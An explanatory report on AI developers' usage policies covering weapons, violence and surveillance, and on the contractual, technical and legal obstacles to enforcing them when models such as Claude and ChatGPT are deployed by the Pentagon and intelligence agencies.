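# AI developers' usage policies on violence, weapons and surveillance, and whether they can be enforced in national-security deployments

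## How AI models reach military users, and what enforcing a usage policy requires

An AI company's usage policy, or acceptable-use policy, sets out what customers may not do with its models, and commonly restricts violence, weapons design and surveillance. Several companies with such policies also sell models to American intelligence agencies and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Much of these customers' work involves violence, weapons and surveillance. The companies have dealt with this partly by writing looser terms for governments, though some keep a few limits even in those terms. It is less clear what a company could do if a government ignored those limits, because the government works in secret and has far more power than its supplier.

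### Models, developers and integrators

The products in question are large language models, programs that have learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and use them to answer written requests, or prompts. A model composes each answer by sampling from a range of likely ones. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), this means that the same prompt can produce different answers and that some answers can sound confident but be wrong. With access to tools, a model can also act as an agent, writing and running code, looking things up, and carrying out long tasks with little supervision.

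The developer is the company that trains the model and writes the usage policy. Anthropic develops Claude, OpenAI develops ChatGPT, Google develops Gemini, and Elon Musk's xAI developed Grok. An integrator builds a developer's model into a larger system and supplies that system to the government. The most important integrator here is Palantir, a data-analysis company that has mainly served government and defence customers. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, which rent out computing power, sometimes act as integrators too.

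Most military users of these models use them for office work. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists summarising policy documents, drafting contracting materials and producing compliance checklists. Pentagon officials have boasted of using AI to write reports to Congress (Hale, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, 2026). The same kind of model is also used for work much closer to the fighting. Anthropic names intelligence analysis, support for military operations, and software engineering for offensive and defensive cyber operations among the defence uses of Claude.

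The Pentagon's dealings with commercial AI developers go back to Project Maven, which it started in 2017 to get software that could detect, tag and track people and objects in surveillance imagery. Google worked on the project, but after employees protested and some resigned, the company said in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. But Anthropic refused to accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for every purpose the law permits, whatever the usage policy says. The company insisted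 on keeping two bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

### From the developer to the user's desk

How Claude came to be used in classified work is unusually well documented, because the lawsuit put much of that history on the public record and the two sides did not dispute the basic facts.

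Anthropic makes a special family of models for national-security customers, called Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), these models refuse less often when a user gives them classified information, and they are better at handling the languages and cybersecurity data that matter to intelligence agencies.

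An ordinary customer typically sends prompts over the internet to a model that the developer runs. A classified network is closed to anyone without clearance, so Anthropic has to deliver the model to the customer. Under a partnership from November 2024, Amazon Web Services provides the computing infrastructure and Palantir builds Claude into its own AI Platform, according to the companies' release in TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024). The Pentagon grades cloud systems by "Impact Level", based on how sensitive the data on them may be. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified data, and Level 6 covers secret data. The Palantir system that received Claude was rated Level 6, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024).

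The cloud provider and the Pentagon test the model before anyone uses it for real work. They look for security flaws. They also give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with that of other models and people. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, but answers questions and responds to feedback. Anthropic also needs a security clearance to support classified projects, and the vetting took 18 months.

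An "authorising official" approves a system to run on a government network and accepts the security risk of running it. The approval covers the whole system, of which the model is one part. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency held this role for Palantir's Maven Smart System until a March 2026 memo moved it to the Pentagon's research and engineering office, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

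An analyst then opens the integrator's software and types a question. The software passes the question to the model, often with documents or data from the agency's files, and shows the answer. Anthropic cannot see the question. The model does not change while it is in service. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement and send it through the same tests.

Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, is the best-known case of a language model operating close to the use of force. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes a digital map display that every US combatant command already uses. The software speeds up target selection by combining intelligence and data streams that used to be in separate systems. The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, *Maven is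 becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). Palantir's contract for Maven began at $480 million in May 2024 and had a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion a year later.

The 2026 war with Iran sped up Maven's spread. Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, a senior Pentagon official told a conference that month, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Corps opened it to all its commands in October. At the September conference, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. Stanley was promoting his own programme, and his claim doesn't show how much of the work a language model did. Maven also contains other kinds of AI, including the image recognition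 that Project Maven began with, and the offices in charge have said very little publicly about how the parts fit together. Those parts have included Claude, which the Pentagon removed in 2026, and a government version of Grok.

GenAI.mil is a web portal where military and civilian staff can choose a chatbot. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 with only Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). It would also have offered Claude if not for the dispute. Although the portal holds sensitive but unclassified information, adding a model is still slow. Work on the military version of ChatGPT started in February and took until August. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former official said that the Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate environment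 for the model, while the National Security Agency looks for ways that an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they do not want to use the portal's models for combat. About 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used the portal by September 2026, half a million of them nearly every day, according to an official cited in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher number from another official, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. Harper's official also said that the Pentagon would put the most advanced commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks. If it does, an office chatbot will be harder to distinguish from an intelligence tool.

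### The four conditions of enforcement

Suppose a customer has a model and would rather ignore one of the developer's rules. For the developer to enforce the rule, four things have to be true:

- The rule covers the use.
- The developer learns of the use.
- The developer can stop the use, or penalise the customer for it.
- The developer can withstand whatever the customer does in response.

Enforcement requires all four. A developer that can shut off the model still can't respond to a breach it doesn't know about, and knowing about a use doesn't help if the developer's own terms allow it. Training the model to refuse forbidden requests is a partial shortcut, because a refusal can stop the use without anyone at the company knowing. This only works if the model can recognise the forbidden use from the information it receives.

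Customers probably follow the rules most of the time without enforcement, because they signed a contract or because their own lawyers insist. Enforcement is for the remaining cases, in which outsiders have little reason to trust a rule that depends entirely on the customer's goodwill.

With an ordinary commercial customer, a developer can often meet all four conditions. Suppose a criminal group opens twenty accounts with a developer and has the model write messages from a fake bank. The usage policy forbids fraud, which clearly includes this. The prompts pass through computers where the developer's safeguards run, so a classifier (a separate program that scores text for signs of forbidden use) can flag them. An employee reads the flagged conversations, notices that the twenty accounts share a payment card, and closes them all. The group can complain, open new accounts under other names, or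 move to an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, so anyone can run it without the developer, but it has no way to hurt the company.

Commercial enforcement is still imperfect. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time but intervene only "in some instances". A careful fraudster may never trigger them. But when the developer does find a breach, it can act the same day and expect no consequence worse than a lost subscription.

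When the user is a military or intelligence agency rather than a fraudster, coverage is the easiest condition to meet, because a developer can always write a rule and try to get it into the contract. But the rules for governments are looser. The terms for Claude on Pentagon platforms already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, so much of what would violate the commercial policy is permitted there. The system around the model can also change. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Maven might go from proposing targets for people to review to being the platform from which commanders direct strikes, and called that "a big deal". A rule about autonomous weapons might be irrelevant to the first use and highly relevant to the second, even if the model is the same.

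It is much less certain that a developer can learn how its model is being used. Anthropic does not see the prompts entered on the Pentagon's systems. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. Secrecy explains only part of this, since GenAI.mil handles unclassified work and OpenAI says that data there also "remains isolated to the government environment".

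Once Claude is on a Pentagon system, Anthropic cannot directly stop a use, because it cannot access the model, alter it or shut it down. The court called the usage policy there "a purely contractual limit". The company could still go to court or decline to supply the next model, but both are slow, and it would first have to find out about the breach.

Better engineering will not fix these gaps, because the abilities a developer would need to enforce its policy are security vulnerabilities from the customer's point of view. A commander has good reason not to want a supplier who can read secret prompts or switch off a tool in the middle of an operation. When the Pentagon set out its case against Anthropic in March 2026, one of its main charges was that the company might do exactly that. The government later retreated from the charge because Anthropic had no such access.

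A government customer can respond to enforcement in ways the fraud ring could not. It can cancel its contract, as any customer can, but it can also bar the developer from other contracts or use emergency powers to compel it to supply the product. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both of these further measures if it did not give up its two limits. One was a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national-security systems. The other was the Defense Production Act, under which the government could have tried to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February.

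## What the usage policies forbid and what they allow governments

Anthropic's public rules would forbid much of what the Pentagon has done with Claude. The company's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November 2026, bans weapons design, targeting software and the tracking of people without their consent. The Pentagon could use Claude for intelligence work and cyber operations because Anthropic had written separate terms for it. Whether a rule covers a use, which is the first condition of enforcement, therefore depends on both the public policy and the developer's agreement with the particular government customer. Outsiders usually have to piece that agreement together from company statements and court papers.

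### The public policies

Anthropic applies its public usage policy to anyone who submits inputs to Claude, including those who use it through a cloud provider or another company's product. Unless separate terms applied, the policy would bind an analyst using Claude through Palantir's software. It regulates uses rather than excluding whole industries, so a missile manufacturer can use Claude to draft staff schedules but not to write guidance software.

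OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, forbid violence and weapons work. They also forbid any use for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". An earlier version had the same approval rule without the words "law enforcement".

| | Anthropic (effective 12 November 2026) | OpenAI (effective 20 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
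| Weapons | Bans designing, making, modifying or testing weapons; developing or operating software for targeting or fire control; arming drones | Bans developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones |
| Violence | Bans facilitating or promoting any act of violence against people, animals or property | Bans use for terrorism or violence |
| Surveillance | Bans tracking a person without consent, live or from stored data, and building tools for doing so | Bans monitoring or profiling people's private information without authorisation, and real-time biometric identification in public places |
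| Policing | Bans making or suggesting decisions to investigate, arrest, charge or sentence | Requires approval; bans predicting that someone will offend from profiling alone |
| Exception for governments | Separate contracts with "certain governmental customers", if Anthropic judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate | Case-by-case approval of a specific partner, use and set of conditions |
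| Limits that governments still face | In the Pentagon's terms: no mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare | No mass domestic surveillance; no use of force or other high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment; no evasion of law or oversight |

OpenAI's permission rule makes one kind of breach easy to recognise. An intelligence agency that uses ChatGPT for its work without approval breaks the rule whatever it types, so OpenAI only has to find out who the customer is. Anthropic has to know what somebody did with Claude to apply its bans. But OpenAI faces the same difficulty once it has approved an agency.

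Anthropic's public usage policy has become stricter. In April, its weapons section dealt largely with making and acquiring weapons (ConductAtlas, *Anthropic Usage Policy*, 2026). The November version expressly covers targeting and fire-control software and the arming of drones (Cornelißen, *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, 2026). Anthropic described most of the changes as clarifications and said they drew on misuse it had seen over the past year, some of it in weapons development and surveillance (Anthropic, *2026 Usage Policy update*, 2026).

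Anthropic also lowered its threshold for acting against a customer. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the two versions of the policy and found that Anthropic used to act if it "learned" of a violation and may now act if it "suspects" one. This should help against ordinary customers who are careful to leave little proof, but not against customers whose prompts Anthropic never sees, because it has no basis for suspecting them.

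### How governments got looser terms

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy listed "military and warfare" among the forbidden uses. Sumability's *OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes*, a short news digest, reported that the company removed the phrase quietly. OpenAI explained that some national-security uses fit its mission, and that it wanted to allow work on cybersecurity tools that protect critical infrastructure. Critics worried about how AI would affect warfare. OpenAI's changelog entry for 10 January 2024 describes the revision only as clearer and more specific to each service.

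The explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the whole change, because OpenAI could have made an exception for defensive cybersecurity and kept the rest of the ban. By dropping the phrase, it also gave up a rule that was unusually easy to apply. A developer can generally tell that its customer is an army, but to enforce a ban on violence or weapons it has to know whether the army used a model to hurt someone, which is much harder to find out.

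Meta and Google loosened their rules soon afterwards. The licence for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, banned military use, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US defence and national-security agencies and their contractors. It argued that the United States would be safer if American open models became the standard ahead of Chinese ones. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledges not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its leaders argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies should work with governments to protect people and support national security. The pledges restricted what Google itself would build, so they were broader in one way than a usage policy, which restricts only customers.

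Both arguments are about which countries should have powerful AI. Neither is evidence that a particular military use is safe, and a critic can accept that democracies need AI while still wanting a ban on, say, autonomous weapons. The best reply is that elected governments should decide such things. OpenAI takes this position in its July 2026 Principles for National Security Partnerships, which leave hard trade-offs over force and privacy to governments that answer to their publics and respect the rule of law. The principles also set several limits that OpenAI won't waive for those governments, so the company evidently doesn't think democratic accountability is enough to settle every question.

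### Anthropic's exceptions and the dispute over policing

Anthropic has made exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies since June 2024. That month it also tightened another part of the policy, announcing in *Updating our Usage Policy* a ban, in every country it serves, on using Claude to find content for a government to censor.

The exceptions Anthropic described publicly were narrow. Under its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, as of December 2025, the company might let a carefully chosen agency use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but the bans on domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation, malicious cyber operations and "the design or use of weapons" remained. In choosing agencies, Anthropic considered their legal powers, safeguards, the strength of democratic oversight, and their willingness to keep talking to the company. The exceptions applied only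 to models at AI Safety Level 2, one of the lower tiers in Anthropic's system for matching safeguards to a model's dangers.

An exception for foreign intelligence is of little use to an agency that investigates people inside the United States. In 2025 the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement had this problem with Anthropic's policy, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, which relayed reporting by the news site Semafor. The agencies felt stifled, and the Trump administration was annoyed. The clauses Gizmodo quoted include a ban on tracking a person's "physical location, emotional state, or communication without their consent".

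The agencies' objection is understandable. Police searching for a kidnapper do so without the kidnapper's consent, and the quoted clause has no exception for a warrant. But a developer that allowed tracking under a warrant would have to take the agency's word that it had one, and would be supplying a tool that can search a million people's records almost as easily as one suspect's. Anthropic's clause avoids both problems but forbids a great deal of ordinary police work.

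Anthropic had reworded its law-enforcement rules that August. The old text contained exceptions for back-office tools and some kinds of analysis, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy update* explained that these had made it hard to tell what was allowed. The company said the new wording did not change what was permitted or prohibited. Anthropic did not relax the rules after the friction became public. The 2025 policy banned "determinations" in criminal justice, while the current one bans making *or suggesting* decisions, including whether to investigate someone. The tracking clause now also covers a person's biometrics, online activities and associations. Police can still use Claude for legal research.

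### What the Pentagon's terms permitted

The Pentagon's terms for Claude allowed far more than the public description of the exceptions would suggest. By January 2026, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, they permitted offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and "certain intelligence collection". Collection is considerably closer to surveillance than analysis is, because it means gathering new material rather than working on what an agency already has.

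Anthropic could argue that its public page and its Pentagon terms were consistent because an authorised military cyber operation is not "malicious". But few readers of that page would have guessed that the company allowed offensive hacking. The other developers' early military agreements were also broad. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to develop prototypes for uses that included logistics, intelligence decisions and general "warfighting".

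In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its remaining restrictions, and the company agreed to drop most of them. It kept only its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, which had been in the Pentagon's terms from the beginning.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). It said that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians. It called mass domestic surveillance of Americans a violation of fundamental rights. If a later model made fewer mistakes than a human soldier, the first reason would no longer apply, and Anthropic would need another argument for keeping the model out of weapons. Better models would strengthen the second reason, because they would make surveillance cheaper and more thorough.

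In emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon's offer to obey the law did not satisfy the company because a promise to use Claude lawfully would not rule out surveillance that the law fails to cover.

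Anthropic said that, to the best of its knowledge, the two limits had never affected a government mission. But it couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so its statement is weak evidence. The Pentagon objected mostly on principle anyway. When Hegseth met the company in February 2026, he called its concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon.

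### What the key words cover

A rule can be in force and still not cover the case that worries people, because its scope depends on how a few words are interpreted. This is especially true of the two limits, which rely on terms such as "fully autonomous" and "mass".

The court describes the first limit as one on "lethal autonomous warfare", while Anthropic's statement uses the phrase "fully autonomous weapons". These are not quite the same. A drone that finds and destroys an empty radar station without any human decision is a fully autonomous weapon but is hard to call lethal.

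The word "fully" matters more. On the usual reading, a weapon is not fully autonomous if a person decides on each attack, however briefly they think about it. At the pace that the Pentagon's AI chief claimed for Maven in the Iran war, US forces struck a target about every four minutes around the clock. The limit doesn't distinguish between one officer approving every strike at that pace, with little time to check anything, and twenty officers sharing the work, who could each spend over an hour on a target.

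In its principles, OpenAI requires human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and warns that reviewers may defer to a system or have too little time to assess its output. It does not require a human decision on every action, so people may decide in advance what type of target a system can attack, where, and for how long. This standard for human judgment is stricter than the one implied by the word "fully", but a decision made hours before the attack may still meet it.

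OpenAI has also described its limit on autonomous weapons in different ways. The company's July 2026 statement, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says that its contracts allow no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes a narrower limit in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, which applies only where law or policy requires human control. *All Lawful Use*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that this requirement is weak because only the Pentagon's own policy specifically addresses autonomous weapons, and that policy is vague. If this is right, the Pentagon could loosen OpenAI's limit by rewriting its policy, unless the contract keeps the older version in force.

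A limit on using a model in autonomous weapons may not cover weapons that the model only helped to build. Suppose Claude writes the software for a drone, engineers test it for a year, and the drone then selects its own targets with no language model on board. Anthropic's public policy forbids this because it bans developing targeting software. It is less clear whether the limit in the Pentagon's terms also forbids it. Anthropic's stated worry, that models are too unreliable to be used in such weapons, applies much better to a model that chooses targets than to one that writes code for people to check.

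No set number of people makes surveillance "mass". The count could include everyone whose data an agency collects, or only those whose records an analyst reads, and the two can differ by a factor of a million. Suppose an agency already has the location records of every phone in a city and asks a model who attended a protest. The agency collects nothing new, and the model might return forty names. Most people would probably still call this mass surveillance because the search covered everyone, but an agency lawyer could argue that it was a query about forty people.

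OpenAI's definition of mass surveillance is longer and does not depend on numbers. It covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring. It also covers inferring sensitive traits in order to disadvantage people, retaliating against people for exercising their rights, and falsifying evidence. These last three uses would be forbidden even on a small scale, which makes the definition stricter than the term "mass surveillance" suggests. But because of the word "unauthorized", a programme that watched millions of people with official authorisation and some constraints might not count as mass surveillance. Amodei was worried about this sort of programme when he said that the law had fallen behind.

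**"Domestic"** can refer to a place or to a group of people. A limit on surveillance of "Americans" protects an Ohioan who works in Toronto, but may not protect a Canadian student in Ohio. Anthropic's statement refers to "mass *domestic* surveillance of Americans", which could exclude both. OpenAI defines domestic surveillance as a government's surveillance of its own population or of other people within its jurisdiction, which clearly includes the student.

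Neither limit protects a Canadian in Canada from the US government. OpenAI's definition is written for governments in general, so it would apply if the Canadian government used ChatGPT to watch Canadians, but it does not stop one country from watching another's population. Anthropic's public policy makes no such distinction and forbids tracking "a person" without consent. People outside the United States lose that protection when Anthropic replaces the public policy with terms that allow foreign intelligence work.

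The distinction between domestic and foreign surveillance fits poorly with Anthropic's argument from fundamental rights, since foreigners have those rights too. A better defence is that surveillance is more dangerous when the government doing it can also arrest the people it watches, break up their protests and interfere in their elections. OpenAI makes a similar argument when it says that mass domestic surveillance undermines the relationship between a government and the people under its jurisdiction. This argument is much less convincing for people in a country where American forces are fighting, because the US government can kill them even though it can't arrest most of them.

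Many of the rules depend on a system's intended purpose. Anthropic's public policy bans improving systems "designed for" forbidden surveillance, and OpenAI's principles call for a special review of systems "intended for targeting". This wording works well for a missile seeker, which has only one use, but badly for something like Maven's map display, which an officer can use to find a fuel truck or to choose what to bomb. A supplier can truthfully say that it designed the display to combine data, even if officers use it to choose targets.

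Purpose also matters when an agency collects more than it was looking for. An analyst who wants only a foreign arms dealer's messages may also collect those of every American who wrote to the dealer. A rule against *intentionally* surveilling Americans would not cover this, but a rule about what the system collects might. Amodei was concerned that Claude could gather more than the user intended, so a limit based on the user's intention would not have addressed his concern.

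### One operation in four steps

Suppose a US military unit fighting a militia abroad has thousands of recordings of the militia's phone calls. The unit uses a language model for more and more of the work.

First, the model summarises the calls. Anthropic's public policy already forbids this if the aim is to follow particular people, because they have not consented and the ban covers stored data. OpenAI's public policy also forbids it, unless the company has approved the unit's use. The special terms are much more permissive. The Pentagon's terms for Claude allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, and OpenAI's principles do not rule out intelligence operations. If the recordings were of Americans and the unit had collected them in bulk, Anthropic's surveillance limit would apply at this first step, as would OpenAI's if the collection was unauthorised or unconstrained.

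Next, the model ranks the callers by how likely they are to be commanders. Anthropic's two limits still do not apply, because the callers are foreigners and nobody has fired a weapon. OpenAI's principles allow the ranking if it only helps an analyst decide whom to look at. They forbid the same ranking if the software automatically places the top fifty people under surveillance, because a machine would then be making a decision with direct consequences for identifiable people.

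Then the model matches the commanders to buildings and proposes targets. Anthropic's exceptions, as publicly described, kept a ban on the use of weapons, which arguably covers this. The two limits alone would not forbid it, as long as a person decides whether to attack. By the time of the dispute, therefore, Anthropic was offering terms under which Claude could help choose whom to kill. OpenAI's position is similar. It states in its principles that uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", and calls for heightened scrutiny of systems that automate substantial parts of the process.

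Finally, the unit connects the model to armed drones, which attack the proposed targets with no further human decision. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare first applies at this step, regardless of how carefully the commander prepared the mission. OpenAI's principles forbid a drone that selects targets without limits. But if the commander has authorised attacks on one type of target, in one valley, for six hours, the unit could argue that it has exercised appropriate human judgment and that each strike needs no separate approval.

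## How far contract terms bind a government customer

A usage policy on a developer's website does not by itself bind the Pentagon. It gains legal force only if an official with authority to make contracts accepts it, or if an integrator accepts it and promises to hold its own customers to it. An analyst who clicks "I agree" on a login screen does not bind the government, because analysts lack that authority.

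A limit that the government has accepted is legally binding. But to enforce it, a developer must work out whom it can sue, and the suit will usually be for money while the model stays in use.

### Who can sue whom

In a direct procurement contract, the developer sells to the agency itself. If the agency breaks a usage limit, the developer first submits a claim to the agency's own contracting officer under the Contract Disputes Act. If the officer rejects the claim, the developer can appeal to a board of contract appeals, a specialist tribunal inside the executive branch, or sue in the US Court of Federal Claims.

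Agencies also buy software through resellers. The reseller holds the contract, with the software company's licence attached. It is unsettled whether the software company can enforce that licence. Avue Technologies, which supplied the Food and Drug Administration through a reseller, accused the agency of breaching its licence. A board dismissed the case because Avue had no contract with the government. In 2024 the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit revived it, holding that Avue could argue that the licence made it a party to a procurement contract, but did not decide whether that argument was correct.

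The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were for prototypes. Congress lets the Pentagon make prototype agreements outside most procurement rules, so the two sides can negotiate nearly everything, including how to settle disputes. This gives a developer more room to protect its usage policy, but it also loses the standard disputes procedure unless it negotiates a replacement. Judges have disagreed about which cases involving these agreements they may hear.

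Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through integrators, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that it was these "platform partners" that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. If an intelligence unit used Claude inside Palantir's software for surveillance that the policy forbids, Anthropic could sue Palantir in an ordinary court, provided Palantir had promised to prevent such use. Suing the Pentagon would be much harder, because it could argue that it never promised Anthropic anything. Palantir could bring a claim under its own Pentagon contract, but it has little reason to sue a major customer over Anthropic's policy.

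The terms also have to match in each contract linking the developer to the government. If Palantir promises Anthropic that nobody will use Claude for mass surveillance, but promises the Pentagon that it can use Claude for any lawful purpose, the Pentagon could carry out lawful mass surveillance without breaching its contract, while Palantir would be in breach of its contract with Anthropic.

### What the procurement rules accept and reject

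US procurement law largely accepts a developer's terms by default. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.212 Computer software* (2026), agencies must buy commercial software under the licences its makers customarily offer the public, provided these are consistent with federal law and "otherwise satisfy the Government's needs". The Pentagon has long had a similar rule. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four trade associations argued that government and industry have relied on commercial contracting practices for decades to get modern technology to agencies.

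The proviso about needs gives an agency wide discretion. If the Pentagon decides that it needs a model for every lawful purpose, a licence that bans some of those purposes does not meet its needs, and the Pentagon can buy from another vendor. Anthropic did not contest this. The court ruled for the company but still described the Pentagon as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

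The government is rewriting these rules. The text in force since 13 March 2026 still covers computer software in section 12.212, while the streamlined version in the Department of Energy's *Part 12* (2026) moves it to 12.107. In June the FAR Council (2026), which is responsible for the regulation, was issuing twelve proposed rules to put the overhaul through formal rulemaking. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* separately rewrites the department's rules on data and copyright.

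Some licence terms are void against the government even if a contracting officer signs them. Officials may not commit money that Congress has not appropriated, so a 2013 rule made clauses unenforceable if they required the government to cover a supplier's losses without limit. In 2018 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, went further with standard terms that struck out clauses putting the government under state law or sending disputes to binding arbitration. The GSA terms also barred suppliers from unilaterally suspending the government's rights, and required a supplier that suspected a breach to file a claim and keep working.

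These rules prevent a developer from closing a government customer's account, which is the quickest way to enforce a ban on using a model for surveillance or weapons, but they do not void the ban itself.

Neither side can normally change a commercial contract alone. SamSearch (2026), a guide to procurement clauses, explains that changes to the standard commercial terms need a written agreement, and that the government cannot order changes on its own, as it can in other contracts. The Pentagon therefore cannot delete a usage limit it has accepted without the developer's agreement, and a developer cannot tighten the rules for an existing government customer by posting a new policy online.

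A contractor generally has to keep performing during a dispute. The standard commercial terms require it, and the overhauled disputes rules, as the Department of Energy (2025) published them, retain a section on the "obligation to continue performance". The standard terms have also long given their disputes paragraph precedence over the supplier's licence. If that paragraph conflicts with a usage policy that lets the developer cut off rule-breakers, the paragraph prevails.

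There may be an exception to the duty to keep working during a dispute. The basic disputes clause requires continued work only for claims "arising under" the contract, which the traditional rules define as claims that another clause of the contract can resolve. Many breaches give rise to claims that merely "relate to" the contract. A developer could argue that misuse of its model falls in this second group, and stop work. But an agency can choose a version of the clause that covers both kinds of claim, and military or intelligence work is an obvious case for using it. A developer that stopped work and then lost the argument would itself be in breach, and the government could charge it for a replacement.

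### Why the usual remedy is money

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. For contracts, Congress has consented mainly to claims for money, brought before the boards of contract appeals or in the Court of Federal Claims. Federal district courts can order an agency to stop violating a statute or the Constitution, but they generally won't order it to honour a contract. Anthropic's 2026 lawsuit alleged retaliation and defective procedure, so a district judge could hear it and grant an injunction, but the judge probably could not have heard a claim that the Pentagon had breached Anthropic's usage policy.

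A developer might instead sue for copyright infringement, arguing that anyone who uses a model outside its licence infringes. A federal statute sends copyright claims against the government, and against contractors acting for it with its consent, to the Court of Federal Claims, where the remedy is again money ("compensation").

Damages against the government can be small. The US Navy installed graphics software from a German company, Bitmanagement, on hundreds of thousands of computers, far more than it had paid for. The Navy was supposed to track how many people used the program at once but did not. Bitmanagement won on liability in 2021 and asked for tens of millions of dollars. In 2022 the court awarded $154,400, largely because relatively few people had used the program.

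Damages for breach of a usage policy would be even harder to calculate. Contract damages compensate the developer for its own loss. If a military unit pays for Claude and uses it to monitor protesters, the protesters are harmed, but Anthropic has still received its full fee. The developer could ask for a fixed payment per breach, but the agency would have to agree, and courts will not enforce a sum meant as punishment.

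The developer also has to prove the breach. The prompts that would show it are on government systems, and the developer's lawyers can't read classified prompts without clearance and the government's permission. An integrator's employee who saw the misuse could commit a crime by describing it to those lawyers. Even outside classified work, the clause GSA drafted in March 2026 required suppliers to follow "eyes off" procedures that keep people from reading government data except where strictly necessary.

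If the developer finds evidence anyway, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep it out of court. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, secrecy prevented judges from deciding whether the contractors had a valid defence. The Supreme Court therefore gave neither side relief and left both where they had been when the case began. The same outcome in a dispute over a usage policy would leave the government still using the model.

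### The "any lawful use" clause

A government can avoid all of these questions by refusing to accept usage limits. Hegseth made this the Pentagon's general policy on 9 January 2026. His memorandum, the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), requires the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the undersecretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

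An early legal analysis on LexBlog noted that the Pentagon had not published the new language. The Pentagon's request to Anthropic the previous autumn suggests how broad that language might be. To get Claude onto GenAI.mil, Anthropic would have had to allow all lawful uses by the Pentagon, its contractors and their subcontractors.

There are serious arguments for such a clause. One is that elected governments should make these decisions. Another is practical. The Pentagon uses several developers' models, sometimes within one piece of software, and an officer who has to check which company's rules apply to which answer will either waste time or ignore the rules. The law is at least the same for every model, and the officer already has lawyers who know it.

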